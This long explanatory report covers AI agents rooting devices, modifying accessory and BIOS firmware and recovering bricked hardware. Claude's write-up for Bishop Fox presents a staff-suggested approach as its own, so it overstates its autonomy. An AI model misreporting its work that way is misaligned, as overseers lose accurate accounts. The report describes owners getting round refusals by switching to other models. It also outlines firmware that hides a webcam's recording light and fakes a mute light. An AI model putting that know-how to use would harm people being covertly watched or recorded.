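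Handover notes would be safer if they recorded whether the agent had measured each fact on the device, read it in a reference file or inferred it. The next model could then retest the few inferences that the rest of the work depended on, which it can't identify from a plain list of findings.

Pardee's results don't show which model was best. GLM-5.3 finished in a day, but it worked on the tablet last and could use what the others had found. Comparing the models would require giving each one the same tablet, notes and time limit. The decisive test of the method was running it on the tablet, because a program either gets root access or doesn't. Many other claims about hardware need independent measurement instead.

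### Two refusals partway through

A refusal is also a reliability problem for the owner, because the agent can continue but stops, and repeating the request may not help. Pardee had worked with Claude for five months before its safeguards stopped it. Most of the diagnosis was ordinary troubleshooting, so the refusal came at a fairly natural place to stop, when the next step was to break through the tablet's protections.

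The goal of the Portal project from the start was to get root access to a locked display, and Claude worked on attack programs for most of the project's 18 days. On 13 March 2026, the owner asked Claude to insert code it had already written into a page it had already built. Claude declined. It described the project as a full attack on a consumer device and pointed out that the techniques would transfer directly to other people's devices. It also apologized for not raising the concern earlier.

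The owner explained that the display was theirs, that Meta had abandoned it and that the goal was a cat toy. Claude declined again and suggested modifying the hardware, choosing another project or asking Meta about an unlocking programme. amemefarmer later searched the project's 30 journal entries and found no sign of hesitation before the last one. The owner had spent about 18 hours on the project and $15 to $20 on model use.

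amemefarmer puts the project at 85% complete when this happened, but the page's own progress list doesn't support that figure. It gives five parts as 100%, 95%, 80%, 70% and 0% complete, for an average of 69%. The last of these was joining all the stages together. The program meant to get root access had not yet succeeded, and the owner describes its remaining problem as a matter of unreliable timing. Inserting the code might have taken only 5,000 tokens, but the owner's estimate for finishing the whole project was 175,000. The refusal may have prevented a success, or it may have ended an attempt that would have failed anyway.

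The refusal came in the third session of the day, after the first two had used up the amount of text that the model could take into account at once. A new session has to start from notes, and a summary of a complete attack may trigger a refusal more readily than the individual steps did. This may explain the timing, but it's conjecture. If it's right, an owner whose agent cooperates in one session can't safely assume it will continue the work in the next.

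### Claims of ownership and the US exemption

Pardee's first message to Kimi K3 included the words "It's my device". In its written reasoning, the model treated this as a claim and considered whether to help. It concluded that rooting one's own device is legal in most jurisdictions, that US law has exemptions for phones and tablets, and that Pardee's request was different from a remote attack on someone else's device.

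Kimi K3 could not verify the claim. The tablet accepted commands from Pardee's computer, which suggests that somebody had unlocked it and approved the connection. That is evidence of possession, but an employee with a company tablet could have done the same. A photograph of a receipt would have added little, because receipts are easy to fake. Kimi K3 therefore had to act on a plausible story, as did Claude when given a similar one about the Portal.

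Kimi K3 was broadly right on US copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions every three years, and the current set took effect on 28 October 2024, according to the National Law Review. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) allows circumvention on smartphones and portable, general-purpose mobile devices in order to run lawfully obtained applications or to remove software. Pardee wanted to remove Amazon's packages, which fits the second purpose well. The Portal+ fits the exemption less clearly because it is a large display made to stand in one room.

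The exemption covers only the act of circumvention. Section 1201 separately restricts supplying others with circumvention tools, and the Librarian's exemptions do not lift that restriction. Someone who may lawfully root a tablet may therefore still be barred from distributing the program that did it. The exemption also doesn't settle whether a company breaks the law when its model writes such a program for a customer.

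### Whether the agents should have stopped

Claude's objection about other people's devices holds even if the ownership claim is true. A program that breaks into one Portal may work on any other with the same software, and Meta no longer fixes the flaws. These displays have a camera and eight microphones, and many are presumably still in people's homes. amemefarmer argues that the attack requires physical access, but the same page describes it as happening over Wi-Fi, so an attacker would only need to be nearby. The owner also published a detailed account of the unfinished work, which makes the information available to others.

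The objection is weaker for Pardee's tablet, because the agent accessed it through a connection the owner had set up. The method could still help someone attack a similar unpatched tablet, but the attacker would probably need a way to run programs on it first.

Both owners could argue that refusals mainly changed which model they used. Pardee had root access less than two weeks after turning to Kimi K3. amemefarmer reports that ChatGPT also declined to finish the Portal attack, while DeepSeek, a Chinese model, responded positively. amemefarmer warns that refusals lead American researchers to send sensitive technical details to companies whose privacy policies they can't enforce. But people who gave up after the first refusal are less likely to have written about it, so these two cases can't show how many attempts refusals prevent.

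Preventing owners from reusing working hardware also causes harm. *You Bought It They Bricked It* uses the term "non-consensual e-waste" for devices that people have to replace because a vendor withdrew the software or permission to use them. One of its examples is Spotify's Car Thing, a $90 car accessory that the company discontinued five months after launch and later disabled. The Portal's owner faced the same general problem, with no official way to install other software.

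amemefarmer's most specific complaint concerns timing, and the advice drawn from it is to refuse early or not at all. The first half is sound. Claude knew the purpose of the Portal project at the start, and an answer on day one would have saved the owner 18 hours. The second half would create an obvious loophole, because anyone could get help with a harmful project by beginning with its harmless parts. An agent also learns more as the work proceeds, and its earlier help isn't a good reason to provide more.

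Neither refusal damaged a device, because each agent stopped while the device was in a stable state. But an agent that erases the old firmware and then refuses to write the new one may brick the device, just as a power cut at that moment could.

Owners can reduce this risk by describing the whole job, including any protections the agent will have to bypass, before it runs its first command. Even if the agent agrees, a later session may refuse to continue, so it is safer to have the harness run the dangerous part as a single operation, in which an ordinary program erases the memory, writes the new firmware and reads it back without consulting the model. The agent can still refuse to start that program, but it can't abandon the device halfway through.

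## Rewritten firmware in PC accessories and a laptop

Pardee's agents had to get past a lock before they could change the tablet. Many PC accessories have no such lock and accept new firmware from any program on the computer they plug into. In August 2026 Chaz Schlarp drew attention with an account of what Claude had done with five accessories. TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* describes Schlarp as a senior security engineer at Amazon. The press also covered a second project that month, in which Claude Code helped an owner change the BIOS of an HP laptop. A mistake there does more damage, because a bad BIOS stops the whole computer from starting, whereas a bad write to a webcam ruins only the webcam.

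### Five accessories in 13 hours

Schlarp followed much the same procedure for each device, as *Everything I own, owned* describes. Schlarp gave Claude Opus 5 the manufacturer's firmware and update program, along with a connection to the device, and asked it to document the firmware, write its own update program, find out how the device checked updates, and look for hidden functions. At this stage, the prompt allowed Claude to interact with the device only in ways that didn't change it. This restriction was an instruction in plain language, like Cobanov's rule against uninstalling packages.

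| Device | Agent hours | Prompts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insta360 Link webcam | 3.7 | 33 | Modified firmware runs on the camera and keeps its recording light off |
| ASUS PG42UQ monitor | 1.2 | 13 | Claude found how to remove an unwanted reminder, but Schlarp has not written the change to the monitor |
| Shure MV7 microphone | 4.2 | 32 | A web page now controls the microphone's settings, including its mute light |
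| Elgato Cam Link 4K video adapter | 1.5 | 10 | Claude produced a working update program overnight, unattended |
| Elgato Key Light Mini | 2.4 | 10 | Modified firmware with a new device name runs on the light, despite signed updates |
| **Total** | **13.0** | **98** | |

Schlarp took the hours from Claude Code's session logs and removed the long idle gaps. The hours don't include Schlarp's own time, which was spread over two weeks of evenings. Some of the 98 prompts were one-word messages telling Claude to keep going, so the count probably overstates how much direction it needed. But a security engineer who knew what to ask for wrote the prompts, and another owner might need more.

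The evidence is good for the webcam and the Key Light, because Schlarp could see the result on the device. It is weakest for the monitor. Schlarp wanted to remove a message that recommends "pixel cleaning" after eight hours of use, and Claude identified the part of the firmware to change. To confirm this, Schlarp would have to write the new firmware to the monitor and leave it on for more than eight hours. The monitor, like Espressif's chips, has two firmware slots, so it may be possible to recover from a failed write, but Schlarp still hasn't dared to try it on such an expensive screen.

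### Lights that give false information

Schlarp wanted to find out whether new firmware could keep the Insta360 Link webcam's green light off during recording, as an earlier attack called iSeeYou had done with the recording lights on other cameras, and it did. The webcam also has a motor that tilts the lens down when the camera is idle, so an attentive owner might still notice that it was recording.

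USB commands can switch the microphone's mute light on or off regardless of whether the microphone is muted, without any change to its firmware. Other commands can disable the touch panel, so the owner can't mute the microphone by hand. Someone could therefore speak freely beside a live microphone that appears to be muted.

The device's software controls both lights, so an attacker who controls that software also controls the lights. This makes them a poor check, for the same reason that an agent's own report of success is a poor one. Covering the lens or unplugging the microphone works whatever the firmware does.

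### About 18 writes to an HP laptop

The owner of the HP laptop described the project on Reddit under the name Reddit_2049. HP had hidden many BIOS settings on this consumer model, the 15-dw1036ne, and the laptop stopped with a corruption warning if anyone modified the BIOS. The owner found no published way around this and gave Claude Code a backup copy of the BIOS to study.

According to *Claude Code взломал BIOS ноутбука HP и открыл 55 скрытых настроек* (Antipov, 2026), the menu had left out 27 of the 55 "hidden settings" and had shown the other 28 as fields that the owner could not edit. The owner also gained four tabs, for advanced, power, debugging and start-up options. HP's firmware already contained all of these settings and tabs.

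Antipov describes only hidden settings and a signature check, though Tom's Hardware guessed in *AI enthusiast unlocks and mods BIOS with Claude Code* that a previous owner had left a password on the laptop. A digital signature is a value that the manufacturer calculates from a file with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. The modified BIOS no longer enforces the check, and nobody obtained HP's key or forged a signature. Antipov and TechRadar's *Could this be the end of BIOS-locked laptops?* both correct Tom's Hardware's claim that AI had defeated RSA-2048, the signature method that HP used.

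Claude worked with the owner, who repeatedly gave it parts of the firmware and the results of earlier tests. The owner went through about 18 write cycles before one version worked. If that count includes the times the owner restored the original firmware, fewer than 18 versions failed.

The owner then published a script that backs up the BIOS and makes the same changes, but warned that it might fail even on another 15-dw1036ne. The part of the script that reveals the tabs did not work on a different HP board. Pardee's agents had trouble with a similar mismatch between builds, but a script that makes changes on the wrong board can leave a laptop unable to start.

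### Copying the whole chip

A PC's BIOS sits in a flash chip on the main board. The computer normally rewrites this chip itself, but it can't do so if it won't start. An external programmer is a small adapter that connects the chip to a second computer, which can save the chip's contents to a file before a change and write them back if the first computer won't start. Some devices have a recovery mode that makes the programmer unnecessary.

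Reddit_2049 copied the laptop's firmware before changing anything, and writing that copy back revived the laptop after failed attempts. None of the accounts mentions testing the copy before the first risky write, so the owner may not have known it worked until the laptop depended on it.

In *Fixing a bricked AMD 7040 series Framework 13” laptop with $20 tools*, the Canadian programmer Quantum (2026) describes a more careful procedure for repairing a laptop that an official BIOS update had bricked. Quantum read the chip five times through spring-loaded pins held down by hand, then compared the hashes. Only the first, fourth and fifth reads matched, so at least two of the five contained errors. After writing to the chip, Quantum read it again and compared the result with the intended file.

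Matching reads rule out random errors but not a fault that repeats. TinyUSB's connection to its WCH boards returned the same wrong word every time, so two such reads would match. The owner or an agent should also confirm that the copy contains a recognisable BIOS. The most convincing test is to start the machine from the copy. If the chip sits in a socket, the owner can do this with a spare chip and keep the original safe.

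Doug Brown, who blogs about old hardware, relied on a backup and better testing when fixing a motherboard from a 2008 eMachines computer. The board ran well with 8 GB of memory but froze when Brown opened the BIOS settings. *Fixing an eMachines EL1200 BIOS bug with Claude* (Downtown Doug Brown, 2026) recounts that Claude found the cause and produced a new BIOS in a little over half an hour. Claude also predicted that a single 4 GB module would cause the same freeze, which Brown confirmed before writing anything to the board.

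The bug was in the code that displayed the size of each memory module. To turn the size in megabytes into text, the code divided it by ten, and the result had to fit in eight bits, so it could be at most 255. A 2 GB module (2,048 MB) gave 204, which fit, but a 4 GB module (4,096 MB) gave 409, which crashed the program.

Claude's diagnosis was right, but its first BIOS bricked the board because Claude had moved several components that had to stay at fixed positions in the file. The flashing tool had read the chip back and reported "VERIFIED", but this confirmed only that the chip held the file Claude had made. Claude realised its mistake within six minutes of hearing that the board had failed.

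Brown asked for more testing before the second attempt, because each recovery would take a lot of work. Claude wrote a simple simulated processor, ran the corrected routine on it with 8 GB of memory, and checked that the BIOS's own code could unpack the new component. Brown had to lift one of the chip's pins off the board with a soldering iron before the chip programmer could detect it. The original BIOS started normally, which showed that the backup worked, and Claude's second version then fixed the bug.

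Brown's tests replaced some of the trial and error that the HP owner went through. The work was also checked more thoroughly than in an earlier case from June 2025. Hackaday's *ChatGPT patched a BIOS binary and it worked* (2025) describes an owner who copied a tablet's BIOS with a chip programmer, had ChatGPT modify it so that Linux would install, and wrote it straight back. The tablet started the Linux installer, but with many bugs.

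### Damage that a backup can't repair

A chip programmer can destroy the board. Quantum's chip required 1.8 volts, and a cheap programmer that Quantum tested put 4.8 volts on pins that should have carried 3.3. Connecting the probe backwards can also burn out the chip or the whole board, and the backup is then useless until the owner replaces the hardware.

The fault may also lie outside the copied chip. In *Success in recovering from bad BIOS upgrade*, a thread on Framework's forum, one owner successfully rewrote the BIOS chip, but the laptop still froze at random and would not save its settings. Some HP business laptops can tie their BIOS locks to a separate security chip, according to Tom's Hardware. Restoring the BIOS chip would not restore anything stored on the security chip.

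A generic BIOS image lacks the machine-specific data that a backup from the same machine would contain. Quantum had no copy from before the failed update, and Framework would not provide one, so Quantum extracted an image from the official update. The laptop started, but its serial number had become 1234567890, and its custom settings and the record of where to find the operating system were gone. Quantum kept a copy of the damaged BIOS because it probably still contained the correct serial number.

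A backup also doesn't protect against a change that weakens security but still lets the machine start. TechRadar notes that the modified HP laptop is permanently more exposed to firmware implants (malicious programs hidden in firmware). Restoring HP's original BIOS would remove an implant in the BIOS chip, but an owner whose laptop works has no reason to do so. If the implant was there before the owner made the backup, the backup contains it too.

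### Signed firmware and control by the owner

Four of Schlarp's five devices did not check who had written an update. At most they used a checksum, a short value that reveals accidental damage to a file. An attacker who changes the file can calculate a new checksum to match.

The missing authentication makes these devices easy both to repair and to attack. An owner who wants to remove a reminder from a monitor and an attacker who wants to switch off a camera's light both need the device to accept firmware that the manufacturer did not approve. The attacker may not need to touch the device, because malicious software on the owner's computer can use the same USB connection as the owner's agent.

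Writing an implant used to take a lot of work for each device model, and people associated it with state-sponsored attackers. Schlarp estimates the agent's share of that work at a few hours per device. Schlarp worries about a worm that studies the accessories around an infected computer and spreads into them, using the victim's own hardware for testing. Schlarp suspects that one may already exist but has no evidence. The fall in labour is better supported, since the session logs record it for five devices. Schlarp reported everything in the post to the manufacturers.

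Signed updates would prevent the simplest attacks. SonicWall, a firewall maker then owned by Dell, made this argument after unauthorised code was found in a product from its competitor Juniper. It told customers that its firewalls could run only firmware its engineers had certified. The argument is strong for firewalls, because a company's whole network depends on its firewall and few customers want to rewrite the firmware.

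Signing firmware updates does not prevent every problem. Elgato signs updates for the Key Light Mini, which anyone on the same Wi-Fi network can control. But the light checks the signature only when it installs an update, not each time it starts, and Claude found a separate flaw that let Schlarp install modified firmware. Signing alone would not have protected the microphone's mute light, which responds to ordinary commands. A signature also shows who approved the firmware but not whether it works, so it does not prevent a manufacturer from distributing a faulty update, as Framework did.

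The case for letting owners install their own firmware is strongest for old hardware. Nobody was going to issue an official fix for Brown's 2008 motherboard, so a board that ran only signed firmware would have kept the bug. TechRadar makes a similar point about locked laptops that people would otherwise throw away. Framework told Quantum to buy a new main board for at least CA$500, while the tools for the repair cost US$20.41.

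Firmware restrictions can also protect a company's prices rather than its customers. Intel prevents owners of some of its processors from running them faster than their rated speed. It opposed SkyOC, a workaround from the motherboard maker ASRock, and ASRock withdrew it. Khullar (2026) reported in November, in *Overlocker uses vibecoded BIOS modification to target Intel's non-K overclocking restrictions*, that an enthusiast had used AI to try to revive SkyOC for newer boards. Blocking that project would do little for the enthusiast's security.

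The two sides conflict less if the manufacturer doesn't hold the only key. Some PCs let owners register their own keys for checking the software that starts the machine. A webcam could accept unsigned firmware only while somebody held down a button, which would stop malware from installing it but still let the owner do so. It wouldn't stop a dishonest seller or a visitor left alone with the camera. Still, for accessories like Schlarp's, it would remove most of the remote risk with little inconvenience to people who want to modify them.

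Reddit_2049 had to attach a programmer to the laptop to make the first change, so a remote attacker could not have made it. But the modified BIOS also accepts later changes from other people. If owners could replace HP's key with their own, they would have the same freedom and keep the check.

### A firmware analysis with a known answer

Schlarp could test a modified webcam by looking at it. An agent's explanation of how firmware works is harder to test, because a wrong explanation can be detailed and plausible. One check is a known-answer task, in which the agent solves a problem somebody has already solved and the examiner compares the two solutions.

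Bishop Fox, an American security company, ran such a test on SonicWall firmware. SonicWall encrypts some of its firmware files. Unlike signing, which prevents outsiders from changing files, encryption prevents them from reading the files. Bishop Fox needs readable firmware for nearly all of its research on such products, according to its *Sonicwall Firmware Deep Dive*. One of its senior researchers had worked out by hand how to decrypt one of SonicWall's formats.

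In the 2026 test, described in Bishop Fox's *Cracking Firmware with Claude*, the company gave Claude Code an encrypted firmware file to decrypt, along with decrypted files from another version of the product. The task would have been impossible without those decrypted files. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model than the one Schlarp used. It decrypted the file into a readable archive, which a wrong key would almost certainly not have produced.

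The result could therefore be checked without the human's answer. But because Bishop Fox had that answer, it knew that a solution existed and could have attributed a failure to the agent rather than the task. Its staff could also recognise dead ends and decide when to step in. The company acknowledges that this made the problem easier than original research, where the agent might be looking for something that doesn't exist.

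The test is weaker evidence that Claude worked out the solution itself. Williams (2025), in *Tearing Down (Sonic)Walls*, mentions that Bishop Fox had published the human's walkthrough the previous December. Sonnet 4.5's training data runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, so it may include the walkthrough. Claude got stuck on steps that a memorised walkthrough would have helped with, which suggests that it was not simply repeating one, though a test with an unpublished solution would have settled the question.

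Claude needed help twice. It kept trying to reproduce one layer of encryption by hand until the staff suggested another approach, and later a staff member asked whether it had tried a particular variation. In its write-up, Claude credits the user with the second idea but presents the first as its own. Bishop Fox calls the write-up faithful to how the work unfolded, but someone who read only Claude's version would think it needed less supervision than it did.

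Bishop Fox concluded that Claude had the technical knowledge of a senior researcher and the autonomy of a junior one. Claude could pursue a wrong approach with complete confidence and did not reliably notice when it was stuck. The company recommends that a person check the reasoning at important points and redirect the model when necessary. It expects newer models to do better and thinks they are unlikely to have trouble with the detail that prompted the second intervention.

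One success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. An agent that can solve half of such tasks has a 50% chance of passing a single test, but about a 3% chance of passing five independent ones. The tasks also have to resemble the real job. Decrypting a file puts no hardware at risk, and Claude could try again after every mistake, whereas a mistake in Brown's BIOS meant more soldering.

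## Dead devices brought back through recovery modes

Brown could revive the eMachines motherboard only by connecting a programmer to its BIOS chip. Many smaller devices need just a USB cable, because their main chip has a recovery mode, a fallback that accepts new software when the normal start fails. In March 2026, two owners working with Claude Code published accounts of using such modes on devices that had been dead for months or years. One owner got an e-reader only as far as its lock screen. The other got a desk clock running again, but it now needs a computer to start it.

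### How a chip starts without its storage

When a device receives power, its main chip runs a short program that the manufacturer fixed in the chip's read-only memory (ROM). This ROM code looks for a bootloader in the device's storage and starts it. Petazzoni (2026) explained in *Snagboot*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, that the ROM code generally also offers a recovery route. A computer sends a program over USB, or sometimes over a serial or Ethernet cable, and the ROM code loads it into temporary memory and runs it. Factories use the same route to install a device's first software.

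A bad firmware write can't damage the ROM code, because nothing can rewrite it. A faulty program sent to temporary memory disappears when the power goes off.

The process usually takes at least two programs, because the chip's internal memory is small and the device's larger main memory doesn't work until a program sets it up. Bootlin's *Recovery boot on Rockchip SoCs* describes the steps for Rockchip chips. The computer first sends a small program that prepares the main memory and returns control to the ROM code, then sends a larger program that runs from the main memory. Debian's *sunxi-fel*, the manual for a similar tool for Allwinner chips, warns that using the main memory too early will most likely hang the device. The tool can also read memory, or run code and return to recovery mode, so an agent can inspect the result before choosing its next step.

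Bootlin, the engineering company that Petazzoni runs, wrote Snagboot to replace the separate recovery tools of many chip makers. Snagboot's recovery program starts a working bootloader in the device's temporary memory, which took about ten seconds in Petazzoni's example. A second program then flashes the device by having that bootloader write to permanent storage. A good place for a verification gate is between these two steps, because the agent can already communicate with the device but has not yet changed its permanent storage.

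A program running from temporary memory can still write to the device's storage. A bootloader may also automatically start the device's own operating system, which often writes logs or repairs files. Snagboot's *Recovering* explains how to turn off this automatic start.

Manufacturers can also block recovery. Snagboot can't recover an Allwinner chip once its secure-boot fuse is set, and a fuse on some Microchip chips disables their recovery program. Like Espressif's eFuses, these settings are permanent.

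### An e-reader that reached its lock screen

The e-reader in *Plugging Things In to See What Happens* was a Kobo Clara 2E that had spent six months in a drawer, and its screen and buttons no longer worked. When the owner plugged it into a Mac, a notification identified the new USB device as "SE Blank 6SLL". The ROM code in the Kobo's NXP chip presents this name when it has found nothing it can start and is ready to receive a program. Claude Code diagnosed the signal and listed recovery options. U-Boot, an open-source bootloader found in many small devices, has its own version of the protocol that NXP's chips use to receive programs.

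The owner and the agent compiled NXP's recovery tool, built a version of U-Boot with extra USB features, and sent it to the e-reader's temporary memory. U-Boot ran, and the computer could exchange commands with it. They then sent Kobo's own bootloader the same way. This time the e-reader found its operating system and reached the PIN entry screen.

The lock screen showed that the processor, the display and at least part of the storage still worked, so the owner was probably right that the fault lay in the stored copy of the bootloader. The owner also concluded that the operating system was intact. That is likely, but the lock screen doesn't prove it, because it uses only part of the system.

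Their version of U-Boot could communicate with the computer but couldn't start the internal storage, probably because a file describing the hardware lacked a setting. Kobo's bootloader could read the storage but had no USB recovery features. Neither program could both receive a good bootloader and write it to the storage, so the e-reader remained unrepaired. The account does not mention another possibility, entering the PIN and having Kobo's running system rewrite the bootloader.

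The owner and the agent also spent about 90 minutes on firmware for the wrong Kobo model, which has the same processor on a different board. The owner had misidentified the e-reader, and the agent did not notice, so the owner had to correct it. The USB name didn't help because it identifies only the chip.

The name doesn't identify the fault either. *Kobo Libra 2 (N418) stuck in SDP mode* (nicoden81, June 2026) describes a different Kobo that reported the same name. nicoden81 at first thought that the hardware was sound and the bootloader was corrupt, but the cause was the e-reader's internal 32 GB memory card, which had failed and reported a capacity of only 30 MB. nicoden81 wrote a good image to a new card and verified it, but the e-reader stayed in recovery mode. A different new card worked immediately. nicoden81 suspects that the first replacement was too modern for the old ROM code,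 which is plausible but rests on a comparison of two cards.

### A clock that starts from another computer

The LaMetric Time is a Wi-Fi desk clock with a display of 37 by 8 LEDs. On 24 March, imaznation (2026) announced the recovery of one in *I recovered a bricked LaMetric Time from bare metal with Claude Code*. The clock had been unplugged in a drawer for years. According to imaznation's project repository, *LaMetric Time Recovery*, its internal microSD card had lost its data after so long without power.

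LaMetric customers normally restore the clock by holding down two buttons while switching it on and choosing "restore" from a menu. The menu is presumably stored on the card, in which case it can't appear when the card is dead. The Allwinner chip's recovery mode doesn't need the card, and the chip entered it automatically when nothing else would start.

Web pages had named the wrong chip for this clock, and the recovery mode showed the right one. Claude helped build a minimal version of U-Boot without the standard display drivers, which crashed on the clock. After days of trial and error, a version of Linux started from temporary memory, but the display was blank, so the owner couldn't tell whether it was running.

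In the second week, Claude and the owner worked out how to control the LEDs. They went through dozens of test patterns, with Claude changing the code and the owner reporting which lights came on. They spent most of the third week on sound. One setting was reversed, so every command to turn the speaker on turned it off. Claude eventually found the error by studying the original firmware. In the fourth week, Claude added apps, including weather and a timer.

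The clock now starts in under ten seconds, but it loses all its data when the power goes off and then needs the computer again. Its Wi-Fi doesn't work. The repository also describes a much simpler repair that brings back the original software by undoing two screws and replacing the dead card with one that costs about $5 and holds a recovery image. imaznation recommends the USB method to people who want to understand the hardware or write their own firmware for it.

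For an owner who only wants the clock to work again, the card is the better choice. Testing the old card in a computer's card reader would also have been a quick way to confirm the diagnosis.

### Choosing the next step

A device that looks dead may still respond over USB, so the owner should check for any response before deciding what is wrong. The Kobo responded, but a handheld game console that the same owner tried that week did not, and the owner gave up on it in under ten minutes.

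If the device responds, the next step is to find where its start-up stops. Each program that runs rules out some possible faults, as Kobo's bootloader did when it reached the lock screen. Snagboot's manual strongly recommends a serial connection because its messages show how far the recovery has got.

The agent should then find out what it can read without changing anything, and copy whatever nobody could replace. This should ideally happen before the device's own operating system starts, since that system may write to storage that is already failing. The owner and the agent shared these decisions differently in the two March repairs:

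| Decision | Kobo e-reader | LaMetric clock |
|---|---|---|
| Does it respond? | The owner plugged it in, and the agent explained the signal | The owner plugged it in, and the chip appeared in recovery mode |
| What hardware is it? | The owner chose the wrong model, the agent missed the error, and the owner corrected it | The chip's reply corrected what web pages had said |
| Where does it stop? | They found out together by starting two bootloaders | The agent wrote the tests, and the owner watched the display |
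| What should be copied first? | They had no copy, because the bootloader with USB features couldn't read the storage | The card was dead, so they ran new software without it |
| When should work stop? | The owner left the problem unsolved | The owner continued although a new card would have been enough |

*AI Revives a Dead Sleep Company* (Spurrier, 2026) gives a more detailed record of who decided what, including a timestamped log. The device was a Hello Sense, a bedside sleep monitor whose maker closed in 2017. It came with a small motion sensor, called a pill, that clips to the pillow.

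On 26 July, Spurrier and Claude were trying to read the monitor's storage, but the connection kept failing at the same step. Claude wrote six test scripts in 24 minutes, mostly looking for an error in the messages or their timing. Spurrier then asked about a jumper on the USB adapter, and the problem turned out to be that the adapter was sending 5-volt signals to a chip that needed 3.3 volts. The connection worked six minutes after the question, and they copied all of the monitor's storage before changing it.

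The following night, they were less careful with the pill. Claude finished a flashing script at 12:18 a.m., and Spurrier approved it at 12:21 with "Yep, let's run it". By 12:35 the pill no longer responded. They had installed firmware for version 1.5 of the pill on a version 1, which has the same chip but connects it to other parts through different pins.

Their file matched one of Hello's official files exactly, so nobody questioned it. Spurrier shared Claude's mistaken belief about the hardware when approving the flash. Spurrier discovered the mistake five days later, when a possible replacement pill arrived with ten holes in its circuit board instead of the original's six.

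On 10 August, they revived the pill through a wired debug port, with Spurrier holding tiny spring-loaded pins against the board. By 3:47 a.m., it was running again on factory firmware. They later erased that firmware to try their own versions, and the pill went silent again. The risk was reasonable because they still had the factory files and a connection that worked whatever was on the chip. By early afternoon, another set of factory firmware had restored the pill's radio link to the monitor. Spurrier estimates that the whole detour took 19 days.

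### Repairs that need an open case

Some repairs require opening the computer to reach its firmware chip. MrChromebox.tech publishes replacement firmware for Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's ChromeOS, and its repair instructions begin with the least invasive steps. *Unbricking* advises owners to wait 60 to 90 seconds after a flash, because the laptop may be slow to start, and then to press two keys for a hard reset.

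If the reset fails, many models from 2017 onwards accept new firmware through a debug cable. MrChromebox.tech's *Unbricking/Flashing with a SuzyQable* explains that the owner must open the laptop and disconnect the battery unless they reset certain debugging settings beforehand. The cable doesn't work on a Chromebook that a school or company manages, because enrolment locks the debugging function.

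The last resort is to connect an external programmer to the firmware chip. MrChromebox.tech's *Unbricking/Flashing with a ch341a USB Programmer* tells the owner to disconnect all power, including the battery, and find the right chip, since a similar one nearby holds different firmware that must not be touched. On many models the chip is on the far side of the main board, so the owner has to remove the board to reach it. The programming tool must identify the chip before the owner continues.

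An owner without a backup then saves the faulty firmware before replacing it, as Quantum did, and copies the laptop's serial number and network address from the saved firmware into the new file. The tool checks the write automatically, and the owner then repeats that check, following the guide.

An agent can look up the chip, prepare the file and run the programmer, but the owner has to find the chip and attach the clip the right way round. A photograph would help the agent check both steps itself.

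### When to leave the device alone

Continuing is most dangerous when the next command could remove the last way to recover the device. In the thread *Cautionary tale*, the owner of an OpenWrt One router bricked it on the first day, apparently with a command that erased part of its memory. By the time the owner found the right instructions, the router's built-in failsafe recovery was broken too, and the owner had to order a hardware programmer. The log of the commands was lost, so the owner's account is from memory. The thread does not mention an agent, but an agent can make the same mistake faster than a person.

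The Kobo's owner stopped at a much safer point, while the e-reader still started in recovery mode. The account describes no writes to its storage, so the owner can continue whenever someone builds a better bootloader. In *The journey to running Nerves on a Kobo Clara e-reader*, a developer could likewise try a new boot image on a working Kobo without writing it to storage and risking a bricked device.

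Stopping also makes sense when recent attempts have produced no new information. Claude's six scripts for the Sense each tested a different idea, which is better than repeating one command, but none could measure a voltage. After several failures at the same step, the agent should ask the person to check something it can't see, such as the wiring.

### A motor on the power switch

All of these repairs needed someone beside the device. A developer using Claude to write new software for the PlayStation Portable (PSP), a handheld console that Sony released in 2004, tried to make testing possible without anyone there. Each test by hand took three to five minutes, because someone had to connect a cable, copy the program, start it and reproduce the fault. The developer and Claude added a small server to the program that let Claude send a new version over Wi-Fi, restart the console, press its buttons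 and capture its screen. Each test then took less than 90 seconds, and Claude ran more than 30 in one session without anyone touching the PSP.

The server can't restart a PSP that has frozen completely, because the server has frozen too. The developer therefore designed a mechanism that pushes the power slider with a linear actuator, a small motorised rod. It holds the slider for ten seconds to force the console off, releases it, then pushes it briefly to turn the console back on. The parts cost $55 to $65. The developer estimates that software restarts are enough in about 90% of cases, and the actuator is for the rest.

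A power cycle clears temporary memory and restarts the device, which fixes a fault that exists only in that memory. It does not fix a bad program in permanent storage, which will crash again at every start. To recover from that, the developer installed a tiny recovery program that only joins the Wi-Fi network and accepts files. It starts when someone holds down a shoulder button, so starting it unattended would require a second actuator. The developer describes the result as unbrickable over Wi-Fi, but the recovery program is stored on the console's memory card and would be lost if the card failed.

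Automatic restarts can also hide a fault. The PSP's Wi-Fi connected after only about 80% of cold starts, so the developer added a retry. If the retry also works 80% of the time, the failure rate falls from 20% to 4%. A log that records only final results would then make the connection look much more reliable than it is.

The remaining 4% matters when the harness treats a missing reply as a frozen console. Over 30 restarts, the chance that a healthy PSP fails to connect at least once is:

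1 − 0.96³⁰ ≈ 71%

The actuator would then cut the power to a console that was working normally. If the console was writing to storage at the time, the restart could cause the damage it was meant to repair. If a program writes something harmful and then freezes, every automatic restart repeats the write.

Restarting a device also erases whatever was in temporary memory when it crashed, and that evidence is lost unless the device saved a crash report. The agent may know only that the console stopped, which could have many causes. *The Epic, As It Was Written*, from the same PSP project, recounts that the project's notes listed a standard timing function as crashing the console, "confirmed by testing", although the function worked. It also describes a fault that at first seemed to be in the console's operating system but came from a program overrunning its reserved memory.

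A harness that controls the power should therefore try to save the log and screen before restarting the device. It should count every restart as a test result and never cut the power during a write. If the same program freezes the device at two starts in a row, a third start is unlikely to reveal anything new, so the harness should load the last version that worked or leave the device off until someone can look at it.

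## Undocumented protocols and drivers rebuilt for old hardware

An old device can start normally but be of little use because its control software no longer runs on current computers. Manufacturers often keep the device's protocol private, meaning the messages it accepts and the rules for sending them, so anyone replacing the software may have to work it out. Replacing the software leaves the firmware unchanged, so it is less likely to brick the device than a BIOS repair, but the new program can still erase a disk or drive a motor too far.

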